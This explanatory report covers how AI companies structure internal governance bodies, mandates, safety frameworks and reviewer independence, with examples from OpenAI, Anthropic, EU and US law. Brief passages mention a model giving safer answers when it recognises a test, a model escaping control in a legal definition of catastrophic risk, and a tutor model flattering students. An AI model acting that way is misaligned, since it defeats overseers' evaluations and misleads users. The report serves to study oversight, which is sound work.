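# Internal governance bodies in AI companies: mandates, authority and separation from product teams

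## What an internal governance body is and who decides in an AI company

An internal governance body is a committee, council, officer or trust whose standing task is to oversee decisions that others in the same company make. In AI companies, the most important of these decisions are whether to train a more capable model, whether staff may use it, and whether customers may have it and with which safeguards. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, each have more than one such body. Some can only advise, and a few can stop a release. A body's mandate is the written statement of its purpose, the matters it covers, and what it may and must do. Its decision rights are its defined powers over a decision, such as the power to advise on, delay, veto or reverse it.

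### Who holds which power in a company

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, as most large American companies are, so their governance rules start with Delaware law. Shareholders own the company, elect its directors and must consent to some major transactions, but they do not run the business. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, a board of directors manages the company or directs those who do, unless the company's charter provides otherwise. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, which roughly means that they must put the company's interests ahead of their own and inform themselves before they decide. Courts generally defer to the business decisions of directors who do both, a policy the state explains in Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*.

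The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive and senior managers run the company day to day and assign work to product teams. These teams build and ship models, and their managers judge the teams by the models' delivery and use. Most directors work part-time and depend on executives for much of what they know about the company.

A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still be forced to reverse its decision. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been consistently candid with it. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that he returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and that most of the directors who had removed him were on their way out. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to worries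 about AI safety, so the episode is poor evidence of how a board would handle a dangerous model.

### The conflict of interest

The people who build a model gain revenue, share value and reputation from releasing it. They also have most of the information about it, because they ran the tests and know which ones they skipped. They bear little of the harm if something goes badly wrong. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Nearly all of that harm would fall on people who own no shares in OpenAI and have no say in its decisions.

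Safeguards use resources immediately. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new system for monitoring its models adds a computing overhead of about 20%. A team with a launch date loses capacity it could have used or sold, while the benefit is an avoided accident, which nobody can show in a quarterly review.

Builders have their own reasons to care about safety. A company whose model causes a disaster loses customers and faces lawsuits, and many AI researchers personally worry about safety. Builders also understand the model better than anyone else, so a reviewer who works without them will probably review it badly. These are good reasons to include builders in the process but weaker reasons to let them decide alone, because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, and harm on the scale that OpenAI describes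 could exceed that. Outsiders are badly placed to check those decisions. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little of the evidence to be made public.

### Public benefit corporations, and what can stand above them

One partial remedy is to incorporate as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In a conventional Delaware corporation, directors may consider employees, customers or the public only as far as doing so serves the shareholders' financial interests. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, PBC directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing,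 gives its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long term.

The difference between an ordinary corporation and a public benefit corporation (PBC) is clearest when someone wants to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing Elon Musk's offer, even if they had thought him the wrong person to own a public forum, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a PBC have more discretion. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) describes a July 2026 Delaware ruling on MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students and was running out of cash. A committee of its board had accepted a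 rescue that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%, at $2.25 a share against $15.50 in the last funding round. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better deal. The judge dismissed the case, holding that a PBC's directors are not subject to the usual rule for a sale of control, under which courts ask whether directors sought the best price reasonably available.

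The same law gives the public very little to enforce. Directors satisfy their duty if a balancing decision is informed, disinterested and not one that every sensible person would reject. They owe no legal duty to the people the public benefit is supposed to help. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue over the balance. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. The company must report to shareholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless its charter or bylaws require it. So PBC status allows directors to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make them do so. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says the form gives its board "legal latitude".

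This is why both companies have put a non-profit or a trust above the PBC. Such a body can hold the right to choose directors without owning most of the company. When OpenAI's current structure took effect in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the business, OpenAI Group PBC. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Yet special voting rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the business and replace any of them at will, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Before agreeing not to oppose the arrangement, Delaware's attorney general also secured a stricter rule that directors of the business may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The three-way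 balance therefore no longer applies to those questions.

At Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) holds a special class of stock that pays nothing but lets it elect a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors.

Choosing directors is still very different from deciding whether to release a particular model on a particular day. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had seen nothing in Anthropic's arrangements that explicitly requires that decision to be left to the board.

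### Where a body can sit

A company can place oversight at several levels between the product team and the controlling owner, or outside the company altogether:

- Reviewers inside a team work alongside the builders. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, is an example with a caveat: the *Financial Times* reported that the company disbanded it in July 2026, and OpenAI replies that the team remains, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*.
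- A management committee brings together leaders from several departments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reads the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards and recommends whether it is safe enough to deploy, as the company describes in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.
- A named executive can hold the decision personally. At OpenAI the final call on a release belongs to the chief executive or a designated alternate.
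- A board committee consists of directors. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which belongs to the Foundation's board, can halt a release even when the company's own thresholds would allow it.
- A controlling trust or non-profit, such as the LTBT or the OpenAI Foundation, works mainly through its choice of directors.
- An outside council draws on people who do not work for the company. Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on posts on Facebook and Instagram, is the best-known case.

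The people who work most closely on a model see the raw test results, but they usually report to someone who wants it shipped. Directors and trustees have less to fear from saying no, but they learn about problems late and in summary.

### The three lines model

Banks have a similar difficulty, since traders earn bonuses by taking risks that the whole bank bears. Banks usually address this with the three lines model, which spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. It separates the people who run an activity, the people who monitor its risks and the people who audit both. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional association, published a well-known version in 2013 and revised it in 2020.

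Suppose a company has a model almost ready for release and wants to know whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. The first line is the team that built the model, which runs the tests, adds safeguards and answers for the risk. The second line is the risk, legal and safety specialists who help and challenge the first. They might ask whether the testers gave the model the tools a real attacker would have, or stopped each attempt after ten minutes. The third line is internal audit. Auditors check whether the second line did its job or approved the work without scrutiny, but they do not need to form their own view of the model. They report to the board, so that directors have a source of information other than the executives they oversee.

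The model has known weaknesses. Second-line staff can gradually adopt the outlook of the first-line colleagues they work with every day. They may also lack the expertise to challenge those colleagues, and may see only what the first line chooses to show them. Each of the three groups may assume that another has checked. The model is popular, but there is no good empirical evidence that it reduces risk, and the case for it rests mostly on plausibility.

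AI companies do not fit the three lines model neatly. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) does something close to second-line work, which is overseeing how other teams manage risk, but its members are company leaders, and its recommendations go to executives who are also responsible for the company's commercial results.

### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

Reviewers need a standard to apply, and a safety framework provides one. It is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it must do when a model has them. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those duties begin.

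OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" threshold and a "Critical" one above it. In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for instance, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model counts as Critical if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The duties then begin while the model is still in development, and the 2025 text called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

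OpenAI has since had to apply that upper threshold. In August 2026 it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a forthcoming model, Astra, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was the first model to cross the threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the safeguards it had added, including stricter isolation during development, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. Crossing the threshold therefore triggers duties but does not permanently ban a model. At OpenAI, the people who first judge whether those duties have been met work for the company that wants to release the model.

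Frameworks also deliberately exclude many harms. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new beyond what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. A chatbot that worsens a teenager's depression or a hiring tool that scores women lower would not qualify. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many lesser harms, but a governance body whose mandate covers only the framework has no reason to review them.

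### From ethics boards to release decisions

In the 2010s, companies that wanted to show they took AI ethics seriously tended to set up ethics boards with broad mandates. Microsoft's Aether committee advised its leadership on the challenges and opportunities of AI. Google announced an outside advisory council in 2019 and closed it about a week later, after protests over two of its members. Such boards worked from general principles, and many had no set point at which product teams had to submit a product for review.

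In 2023, the leading developers began to tie oversight to specific models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Both set out tests, thresholds and required safeguards, so a committee had a definite question to answer before a launch. In October 2025, OpenAI's commitments to Delaware's attorney general included the power of its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to halt a release. OpenAI can still change the framework itself, and Constantin reported that it was doing so by August 2026, when Astra was close to the Critical threshold.

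## Dividing the work between bodies and writing their mandates

A company setting up oversight has to decide early how many bodies it needs and which questions each will answer. One option is two committees. A performance committee covers model performance and integrity, meaning whether a model reliably does what the company says it does and whether the tests and safeguards behind that claim are sound. An impact committee covers community impact (effects on users and on groups outside the company) and systemic risk (large-scale harm to society from the most capable models).

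Suppose a developer wants to sell banks a chatbot that it advertises as 97% accurate. The performance committee would ask whether the test questions resembled those that bank customers send. The impact committee would ask who receives the wrong answers, because the 97% average doesn't show whether most of them go to customers writing in their second language.

### The case for two committees

The committees need different evidence. Staff can run performance tests repeatedly under controlled conditions before release. Evidence about impact comes from complaints, records of use, surveys and conversations with people who may never have used the product, and most of it exists only after release. The committees also need different expertise, since judging a test takes machine-learning engineers, statisticians and security specialists, while judging a chatbot's effect on lonely teenagers takes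 a psychologist. A single committee with all of these people would be large, and most of its members would lack the expertise to judge most items.

A bigger problem is that the work runs on different timescales. A release review has a launch date, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most model evaluations. A fall in hiring or a rise in emotional dependence can take years to show. A body responsible for both usually deals with the launch first, because someone is waiting for the answer and delay costs money that week. Nobody is waiting for the finding on dependence, so the body keeps postponing it.

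This argument is based on how committees tend to behave, and nobody has tested it in AI companies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers some support, since its risk-tracking criteria fit biological weapons but exclude harm that builds up slowly.

The people affected also differ. A dissatisfied customer can complain or leave, but a job applicant rejected by a hiring tool is not the developer's customer and may not know the tool exists. A committee that hears only from customers will miss that applicant.

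### The case against

As in the three lines model, each committee can assume that the other is handling a problem. Suppose a tutoring model praises students who get their sums wrong. The performance committee thinks this is a social effect and the impact committee thinks it is a training fault, so neither investigates.

Financial firms have long experience of this difficulty. A review by FMSB, a standards body for wholesale financial markets, drew on discussions with practitioners and observed that problems may persist or recur when several teams share responsibility and nobody answers for the whole (FMSB, 2026). FMSB's earlier review, *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), advised caution about adding intermediate lines to the three lines model, because they can fragment responsibility and duplicate work. These are practitioners' judgments about finance, and they concern splits between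 layers of control more than splits between subjects, but similar problems could arise when AI companies divide work by subject.

Two committees also take up the product team's time, and their demands can conflict. The impact committee might want a chatbot to talk more openly with people who mention suicide, so that they get help instead of a refusal. The performance committee might count every such conversation as a failed safeguard. A product team that dislikes one committee can also describe a problem in a way that sends it to the other.

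Splitting the work between two committees also risks making one junior to the other. If only the performance committee can delay a release, product teams will prepare carefully for its meetings and treat the impact committee's reports as information they don't have to act on.

On balance, two committees make sense in a company with enough products and specialists to keep both busy, provided that every issue has one lead. A company of 60 people would probably do better with one committee and a fixed place on every agenda for slow questions. The EU code similarly allows smaller companies to give the main responsibility for oversight to a single board member.

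### Why the line is hard to draw

Much of the evidence about systemic risk comes from testing the model. To learn whether a model could help someone attack a power grid, staff give it tools and a practice network and watch what it does. The performance committee has to judge whether the test was sound, and the impact committee needs the same results to judge whether the danger is tolerable.

Ordinary performance faults can also become social problems. The EU code lists discriminatory bias, unreliable performance and a tendency to "hallucinate", or make things up, among the possible sources of systemic risk. If a health chatbot gave dangerous advice in only one conversation out of 10,000, it would still do so 5,000 times a week at 50 million conversations a week. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards argue that local AI failures may increasingly escalate into structural disruption, and they want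 assessments of systemic risk to include collective harms explicitly.

Sharing test reports solves only part of this, because the committees often need different tests. OpenAI designs its capability evaluations to approximate the most that a determined attacker could extract, so testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses and give it the best tools available. This is a good way to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability, but it reveals very little about how the finished product, with its safeguards on, responds to a fifteen-year-old in the third hour of a conversation. The impact committee therefore needs the right to commission tests as well as read the reports.

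### Persuasion leaves one framework and enters another

OpenAI's treatment of persuasion shows how a company's oversight can stop covering a risk. The first version of the Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a category of dangerous capability, but the April 2025 version removed it. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm, and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions, such as laws on labeling the origin of AI-generated content.

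The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) no longer reviews persuasion among the capabilities it assesses before a release. According to the change log, the company now handles the risk through policies and investigations, with no committee named as responsible. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views. Its usage policies ban political campaigning and lobbying, and its staff investigate influence operations.

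Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote people on both sides. Oren Etzioni, a former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, said it ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. A safety researcher outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, thought the terms of service were a reasonable place to handle the risk. He said manipulation is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon.

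The anonymous researcher is right that persuasion is hard to measure, but it can be done. Goldman and Kahn also mention work at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. However, the same ability can serve a vaccination campaign or a propaganda operation, and testing the model alone cannot show which one a customer is planning. This is a good reason to assign persuasion to a committee that studies how people use the product, rather than leave it out of every committee's mandate.

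European rules then brought the subject back. In April 2025, some members of the European Parliament objected that a draft of the EU code made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final code, published that July, lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess. The other three are weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of control.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document meant to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and Europe. It covers the same four risks as the code, and the Preparedness Framework remains in force alongside it. Manipulation probably returned as a covered risk because of European law, since California's definition of catastrophic risk does not mention it.

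The return is only partial, because the new framework has no capability tiers for manipulation. It describes three tiers for each of the other three risks, and OpenAI estimates how severe and how probable those harms would be. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluation beforehand. This may be true of influence operations, which involve many accounts and become visible only once the model is in use. Still, the framework sets no level at which a model's ability to manipulate should lead reviewers to hold up a release.

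A company could prevent this kind of gap by barring any committee from dropping a subject until another committee has accepted it in writing.

### Six possible responsibilities

A committee also needs a definite job. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, in *How to design an AI ethics board*, define a board's responsibilities as its purpose, its rights and its duties, which its charter or bylaws typically set out. They propose six that could reduce risk:

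- Advising the board of directors on matters such as research priorities, military partnerships and new investors. This helps only if directors take risks seriously and are able to act on them.
- Overseeing the release of models and the publication of research. An ethics board could set a general strategy, such as releasing a small version first, or review individual models and papers.
- Supporting risk assessments, for instance by pointing out hazards that the company has missed, trying to get past a safety filter or commissioning outside testers.
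- Reviewing the company's risk management practices. Internal audit usually does this, so an ethics board adds most where a company has no internal audit.
- Interpreting the company's ethics principles, for instance by deciding whether releasing an easily misused model would break a promise to be "socially beneficial".
- Acting as a contact point for whistleblowers, which works only if employees know about it and trust it.

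Schuett and colleagues explain how each responsibility might reduce risk, but they do not test whether any of them does. They also note that if the board supports risk assessments, other teams may rely on it and do their own work less thoroughly.

A committee that helps with risk assessments and then reviews the company's risk management is checking its own work. If there are two committees, each could oversee releases and support assessments in its own subject, and the impact committee could interpret the ethics principles. Internal audit or someone else outside both committees should review risk management. Whistleblowing reports should also go to someone outside both committees, since an employee may want to complain about one of them.

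### What a usable mandate contains

A mandate "to promote responsible AI" assigns a committee no specific tasks. A more useful one might require the impact committee to review any companion chatbot before people under 18 can use it, and again six months later. The product team would have to deliver complaints and usage data 15 working days before the meeting, and the committee would reply in writing within ten. A full mandate has seven parts: scope, triggers, duties, powers, resources, publication and amendment. OpenAI's published rules for the SAG provide examples of most of them.

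A mandate's scope lists the subjects the committee covers and specifies who decides doubtful cases. Under the 2025 framework, the SAG decides whether an ambiguous model falls within the rules. A product team making that decision would have a reason to exclude the model.

Triggers are events that start a review without anyone having to volunteer for one. OpenAI lists every frontier model planned for outside release, and any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, even if only staff will use it. It also lists major changes in how customers can use an existing model, and minor updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. These triggers all involve changes to the model or its deployment. An impact committee needs others too, because a product can start harming people without any change to the model. Its triggers could include a thousand similar complaints or a sudden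 rise in use by children.

A committee's duties should require it to reach a conclusion. When the SAG reviews safeguards, it can recommend deployment, request further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and recommend better ones. The wording of a duty can also bias the outcome. The 2025 framework directs the SAG to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is a reasonable way to avoid needless delay, but it also gives management grounds to object to any recommendation that disrupts a launch.

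The mandate should describe a body's powers with verbs that have one meaning, such as "advise", "delay" or "veto". "Oversee" is too vague. For the SAG, the accurate verb is "advise".

A committee that has to borrow engineers from the product team can lose their help without anyone formally overruling it. The EU code's list of resources covers people, money, information and computing power. Its rules for evaluators are more detailed and cover access to past test results and, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. An impact committee would also need a budget for surveys and outside researchers.

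A mandate's publication terms set out what the committee must tell colleagues and the public. OpenAI's framework requires staff to document the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and lets employees request a summary of test results and recommendations, with limits for highly sensitive information. A good mandate would also require a record of which advice management rejected and why, because without one nobody can tell whether the committee has influence or recommends only what management already wants.

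The last part of a mandate, how it can be amended, is easy to neglect. When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, it reduced the SAG's work without changing the group's powers. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the SAG, several senior officers or executive leadership may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI publishes material changes with reasons within 30 days, and presents them to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight". That phrase leaves open whether either body can refuse a change. FMSB recommends that the different lines develop and review their mandates together, which would at least let a committee object before a subject is removed from its mandate.

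### What the law requires

The EU code goes furthest in describing who should do what. Companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act or show compliance by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The underlying rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission due to begin in August 2026.

Commitment 8 of the code requires signatories to define responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. It names four responsibilities and describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient:

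| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumed arrangement |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board in its supervisory role, or an independent council or board |
| Ownership | Executives who run activities that may create the risk, such as the head of research or of product |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or product development |
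| Assurance | A person or group such as the head of internal audit, who reports to the overseeing body on whether the measures are adequate |

This is close to the three lines model, with a board committee above it. Signatories must also provide suitable resources and promote a healthy risk culture. One sign of such a culture is that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. The code divides work by role, so it neither requires nor rules out separate committees for performance and impact.

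California's SB 53, which the Governor of California (2025) described as the country's first frontier AI safety legislation, leaves much more to the company. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for carrying it out. It must also explain how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The law does not require a committee, a responsible executive or any separation from product teams.

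A mandate that a company includes in its framework has some legal force, because the company must follow what it wrote. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith. The drawback is that a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. In its section on responsibility, OpenAI writes that it maintains internal governance structures "designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws". It names the subsidiaries responsible in the United States and Europe and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details.

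New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's wording almost exactly. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires companies to describe their governance practices "in detail", a phrase missing from California's list. The stricter original version, signed in December 2025, required companies to designate senior compliance staff and hire an outside auditor every year, and it banned releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments of March 2026 removed all these provisions. The amendments also gave a new office in the state's financial regulator broad power to write rules, so New York could still demand more.

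Both state laws focus on catastrophic risks. New York counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with certain weapons, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Like OpenAI's framework, this definition leaves out harm that builds up slowly across many people. The EU code is broader, since its examples for identifying risks include threats to public mental health, non-discrimination and economic security. A company that wrote its mandates only to satisfy the state laws would have no reason to create an impact committee for non-catastrophic harm.

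### Sorting eight issues

In the following example, a company with both committees assigns eight issues. The lead committee on each issue is responsible for the outcome, and the other contributes evidence or advice.

| Issue | Needs both? | Lead | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions leaked into the training data, so an advertised score is too high | No | Performance | The company's claim about the model is unsound |
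| An update makes the model invent court cases more often | No | Performance | The fault is technical, and staff can measure and fix it |
| The model gives safer answers when it recognizes a test | Yes | Performance | The tests may be invalid, which also undermines the impact committee's findings |
| The model can carry out an attack on a well-defended hospital network | Yes | Impact | The performance committee checks the tests and safeguards, and the impact committee judges the remaining danger to the public |
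| A hiring tool ranks women lower than equally qualified men | Yes | Impact | Testers measure the gap, but deciding what is fair requires legal and social judgment |
| Some teenagers talk to a chatbot for hours and withdraw from friends | Yes | Impact | The harm appears in use, while the performance committee tests whether safeguards weaken in long conversations |
| A customer plans to replace most of its call-center staff | No | Impact | The model may work perfectly and still cost people their jobs |
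| A political consultancy runs thousands of fake accounts with the model | Yes | Impact | The harm depends on the campaign, while the performance committee checks whether monitoring detects it |

Which committee leads depends on what people would still dispute after seeing the test results. The performance committee leads if they would disagree about whether a measurement was correct, and the impact committee leads if they would accept the measurement but disagree about whether the effect was acceptable.

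Some issues will move between committees. For example, if people representing themselves in court start filing the invented cases, the second issue in the table will need both committees. Their mandates should therefore name one person to assign disputed issues within, say, two working days. The committee that first received the issue should keep it until that person decides.

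## Separating reviewers from product teams

Committees usually rely on staff reviewers to test models, examine safeguards and explain the results. A committee with an excellent mandate can still approve a bad release if its reviewers depend on the people whose work they judge.

### What separation consists of

Suppose a reviewer finds, three weeks before launch, that a companion chatbot's safeguards stop working after two hours of conversation, and a fix would take a month. What happens next depends on her reporting line, her budget, who sets her pay, who controls the tests and what information she can access.

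If a reviewer's manager is also responsible for the launch date, he can ask her to downgrade a fault she has found, or he can move her to other work. She may play down the fault without being asked, because she knows what he wants. Giving her a different manager removes that pressure, but only below the level where the two reporting lines meet. If safety and model development both report to the same vice president, the vice president settles their disputes.

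A reviewer also needs computing time, engineers and perhaps money for outside testers, preferably not from the product team's budget. Even then, the company may not provide what it promised. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to Superalignment, a research team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never gave the team that share and repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

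Pay and promotion have a slower effect. If a reviewer's bonus depends on the launch, reporting a fault costs her money, and if product leaders sit on her promotion panel, it may also hurt her chances of promotion. Companies can also reward careful work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. In a few of them, good documentation for evaluating models had become part of some employees' performance targets.

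A product team that chooses its own tests could limit each test conversation to an hour and miss a fault that appears only after two hours. Reviewers therefore need the right to choose tests, decide what counts as passing and report the results without the product team's approval. They also need the current version of the model, the records of earlier tests and samples of real conversations.

Access is the hardest of these to combine with the others. A separate manager and budget distance the reviewer from the product team, but she learns how the model works from that team. Moving to another department may make her freer to report faults, but she may also lose the conversations that would help her find them.

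### Where reviewers can sit

An embedded reviewer works alongside the product team and usually reports to its manager. She might learn early that engineers plan to train a chatbot on users' ratings, and warn them that lonely users may rate flattery highly. Changing the plan at that stage takes almost no work. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, making a similar case for giving safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

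The embedded reviewer gains this knowledge but is less independent. Her colleagues have worked on the launch for months, she has to fit into their schedule, and she will need their help again on the next launch. Deng and colleagues report that responsible-AI staff, who work on problems such as bias, opacity and harm to users, often work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. In some studies, staff said they had time only for surface-level checks for bias.

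A central team under a head of safety can serve several products. Its members can share tools, compare models and build careers as specialists, and they have a senior manager to argue for them. OpenAI has such a team, Safety Systems. In December 2025 the company advertised for a head of preparedness within it, who would develop threat models, run capability evaluations and set risk thresholds, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). A central team usually hears about problems later than embedded staff do, and it can become a bottleneck when several products launch at once. Its independence also depends on whom the head of safety reports to.

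The greatest separation comes from a risk function that reports to the chief executive or the board, as in the second line of the three lines model. It can have its own budget and challenge the head of research as an equal. But its staff have to ask others for almost all their information, and they may end up checking forms because that is what they are given. Reporting to the chief executive gives the function rank, but the chief executive is also responsible for revenue. An additional reporting line to the board helps, particularly if the board must approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of risk. However, the board is a poor substitute for a manager because it can't supervise daily work.

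A large company can combine these approaches. Embedded reviewers could look for problems early while a central safety team sets their pay and decides their promotions. A small risk function with its own computing budget could rerun a few of the most important tests and give the committee its own opinion. This would cost more and duplicate some work. A small company probably can't afford it, and would do better to hire outside testers whom a director chooses and who report to that director.

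### What responsible-AI staff have told researchers

Most research on people in these jobs consists of interviews, and the early studies found these employees in a weak position. In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", the people whom Silicon Valley companies had made responsible for ethics. They found that ethics owners tried to fit ethics into their companies' existing beliefs that talented engineers can work out what is right, that technical problems have technical solutions, and that the market sets the limits. Deng and colleagues cite the same study as reporting that some staff were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". A reviewer following that instruction would look for harms that might attract press coverage.

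Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organizations for *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*. The practitioners' companies tended to act only under outside pressure, nobody was clearly accountable, and incentives did not reward responsible AI work. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* and found three obstacles: companies organized work around launches, ethics was hard to express in the metrics they used to judge success, and frequent reorganizations broke up the relationships staff relied on. Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

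Pressure to launch has remained a problem. More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues mention that companies often gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Staff described understaffed teams, burnout and resistance from leaders when the work would cost money or delay a launch. These problems were worse at startups because many were struggling to survive.

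Before about 2022, developers often tested for unfair treatment of different groups only after a public incident, or because one employee cared about it. Later studies describe regular procedures, specialist jobs and cross-department oversight committees. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously. Deng and colleagues still find large differences in staffing between responsible-AI work and core development.

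Separating reviewers also does little if product managers have no reason to cooperate with them. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), which draws on interviews with product managers and a survey, found that leaders' commitment, principles and policies were associated with most responsible-AI practices. Incentives were critical for expensive practices that need several teams, such as audits, fairness tests and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail. The answers were self-reported, and the interviewers recruited partly through personal referrals, which may have attracted people who already cared about responsible AI.

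Similar biases probably affect much of this literature. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, only two ran controlled experiments, and only nine included participants from Asia. People who took a job in AI ethics may be quicker than their colleagues to see neglect. The studies also deal mostly with fairness, transparency and privacy, and much less with whether a model can help attack a power grid. Still, so many separate studies describe the same pressure from launches that these reports are very unlikely to come from just a few unhappy employees. The studies are much weaker evidence on which reporting line would relieve that pressure, because they rarely compare arrangements.

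### Evidence from banks and spaceflight

Banks are a more direct comparison. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) scored the risk functions of more than 70 large American bank holding companies. Their index measures the chief risk officer's standing, including whether the officer was a senior executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers the board's risk committee, including its members' experience and how often it met.

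Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher returns and lower tail risk during it. The study measures tail risk by how far a bank's shares fell on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was also associated with lower tail risk in the next. The risk officer might deserve little of the credit, though, because a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and make safer loans. The study controls for other differences between banks, but risk officers were not assigned to banks at random.

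NASA's safety organization depended on the shuttle program for its resources when the space shuttle *Columbia* was lost in 2003. During the launch in January, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but managers did not obtain them. The shuttle broke up on its return on February 1, killing all seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe.

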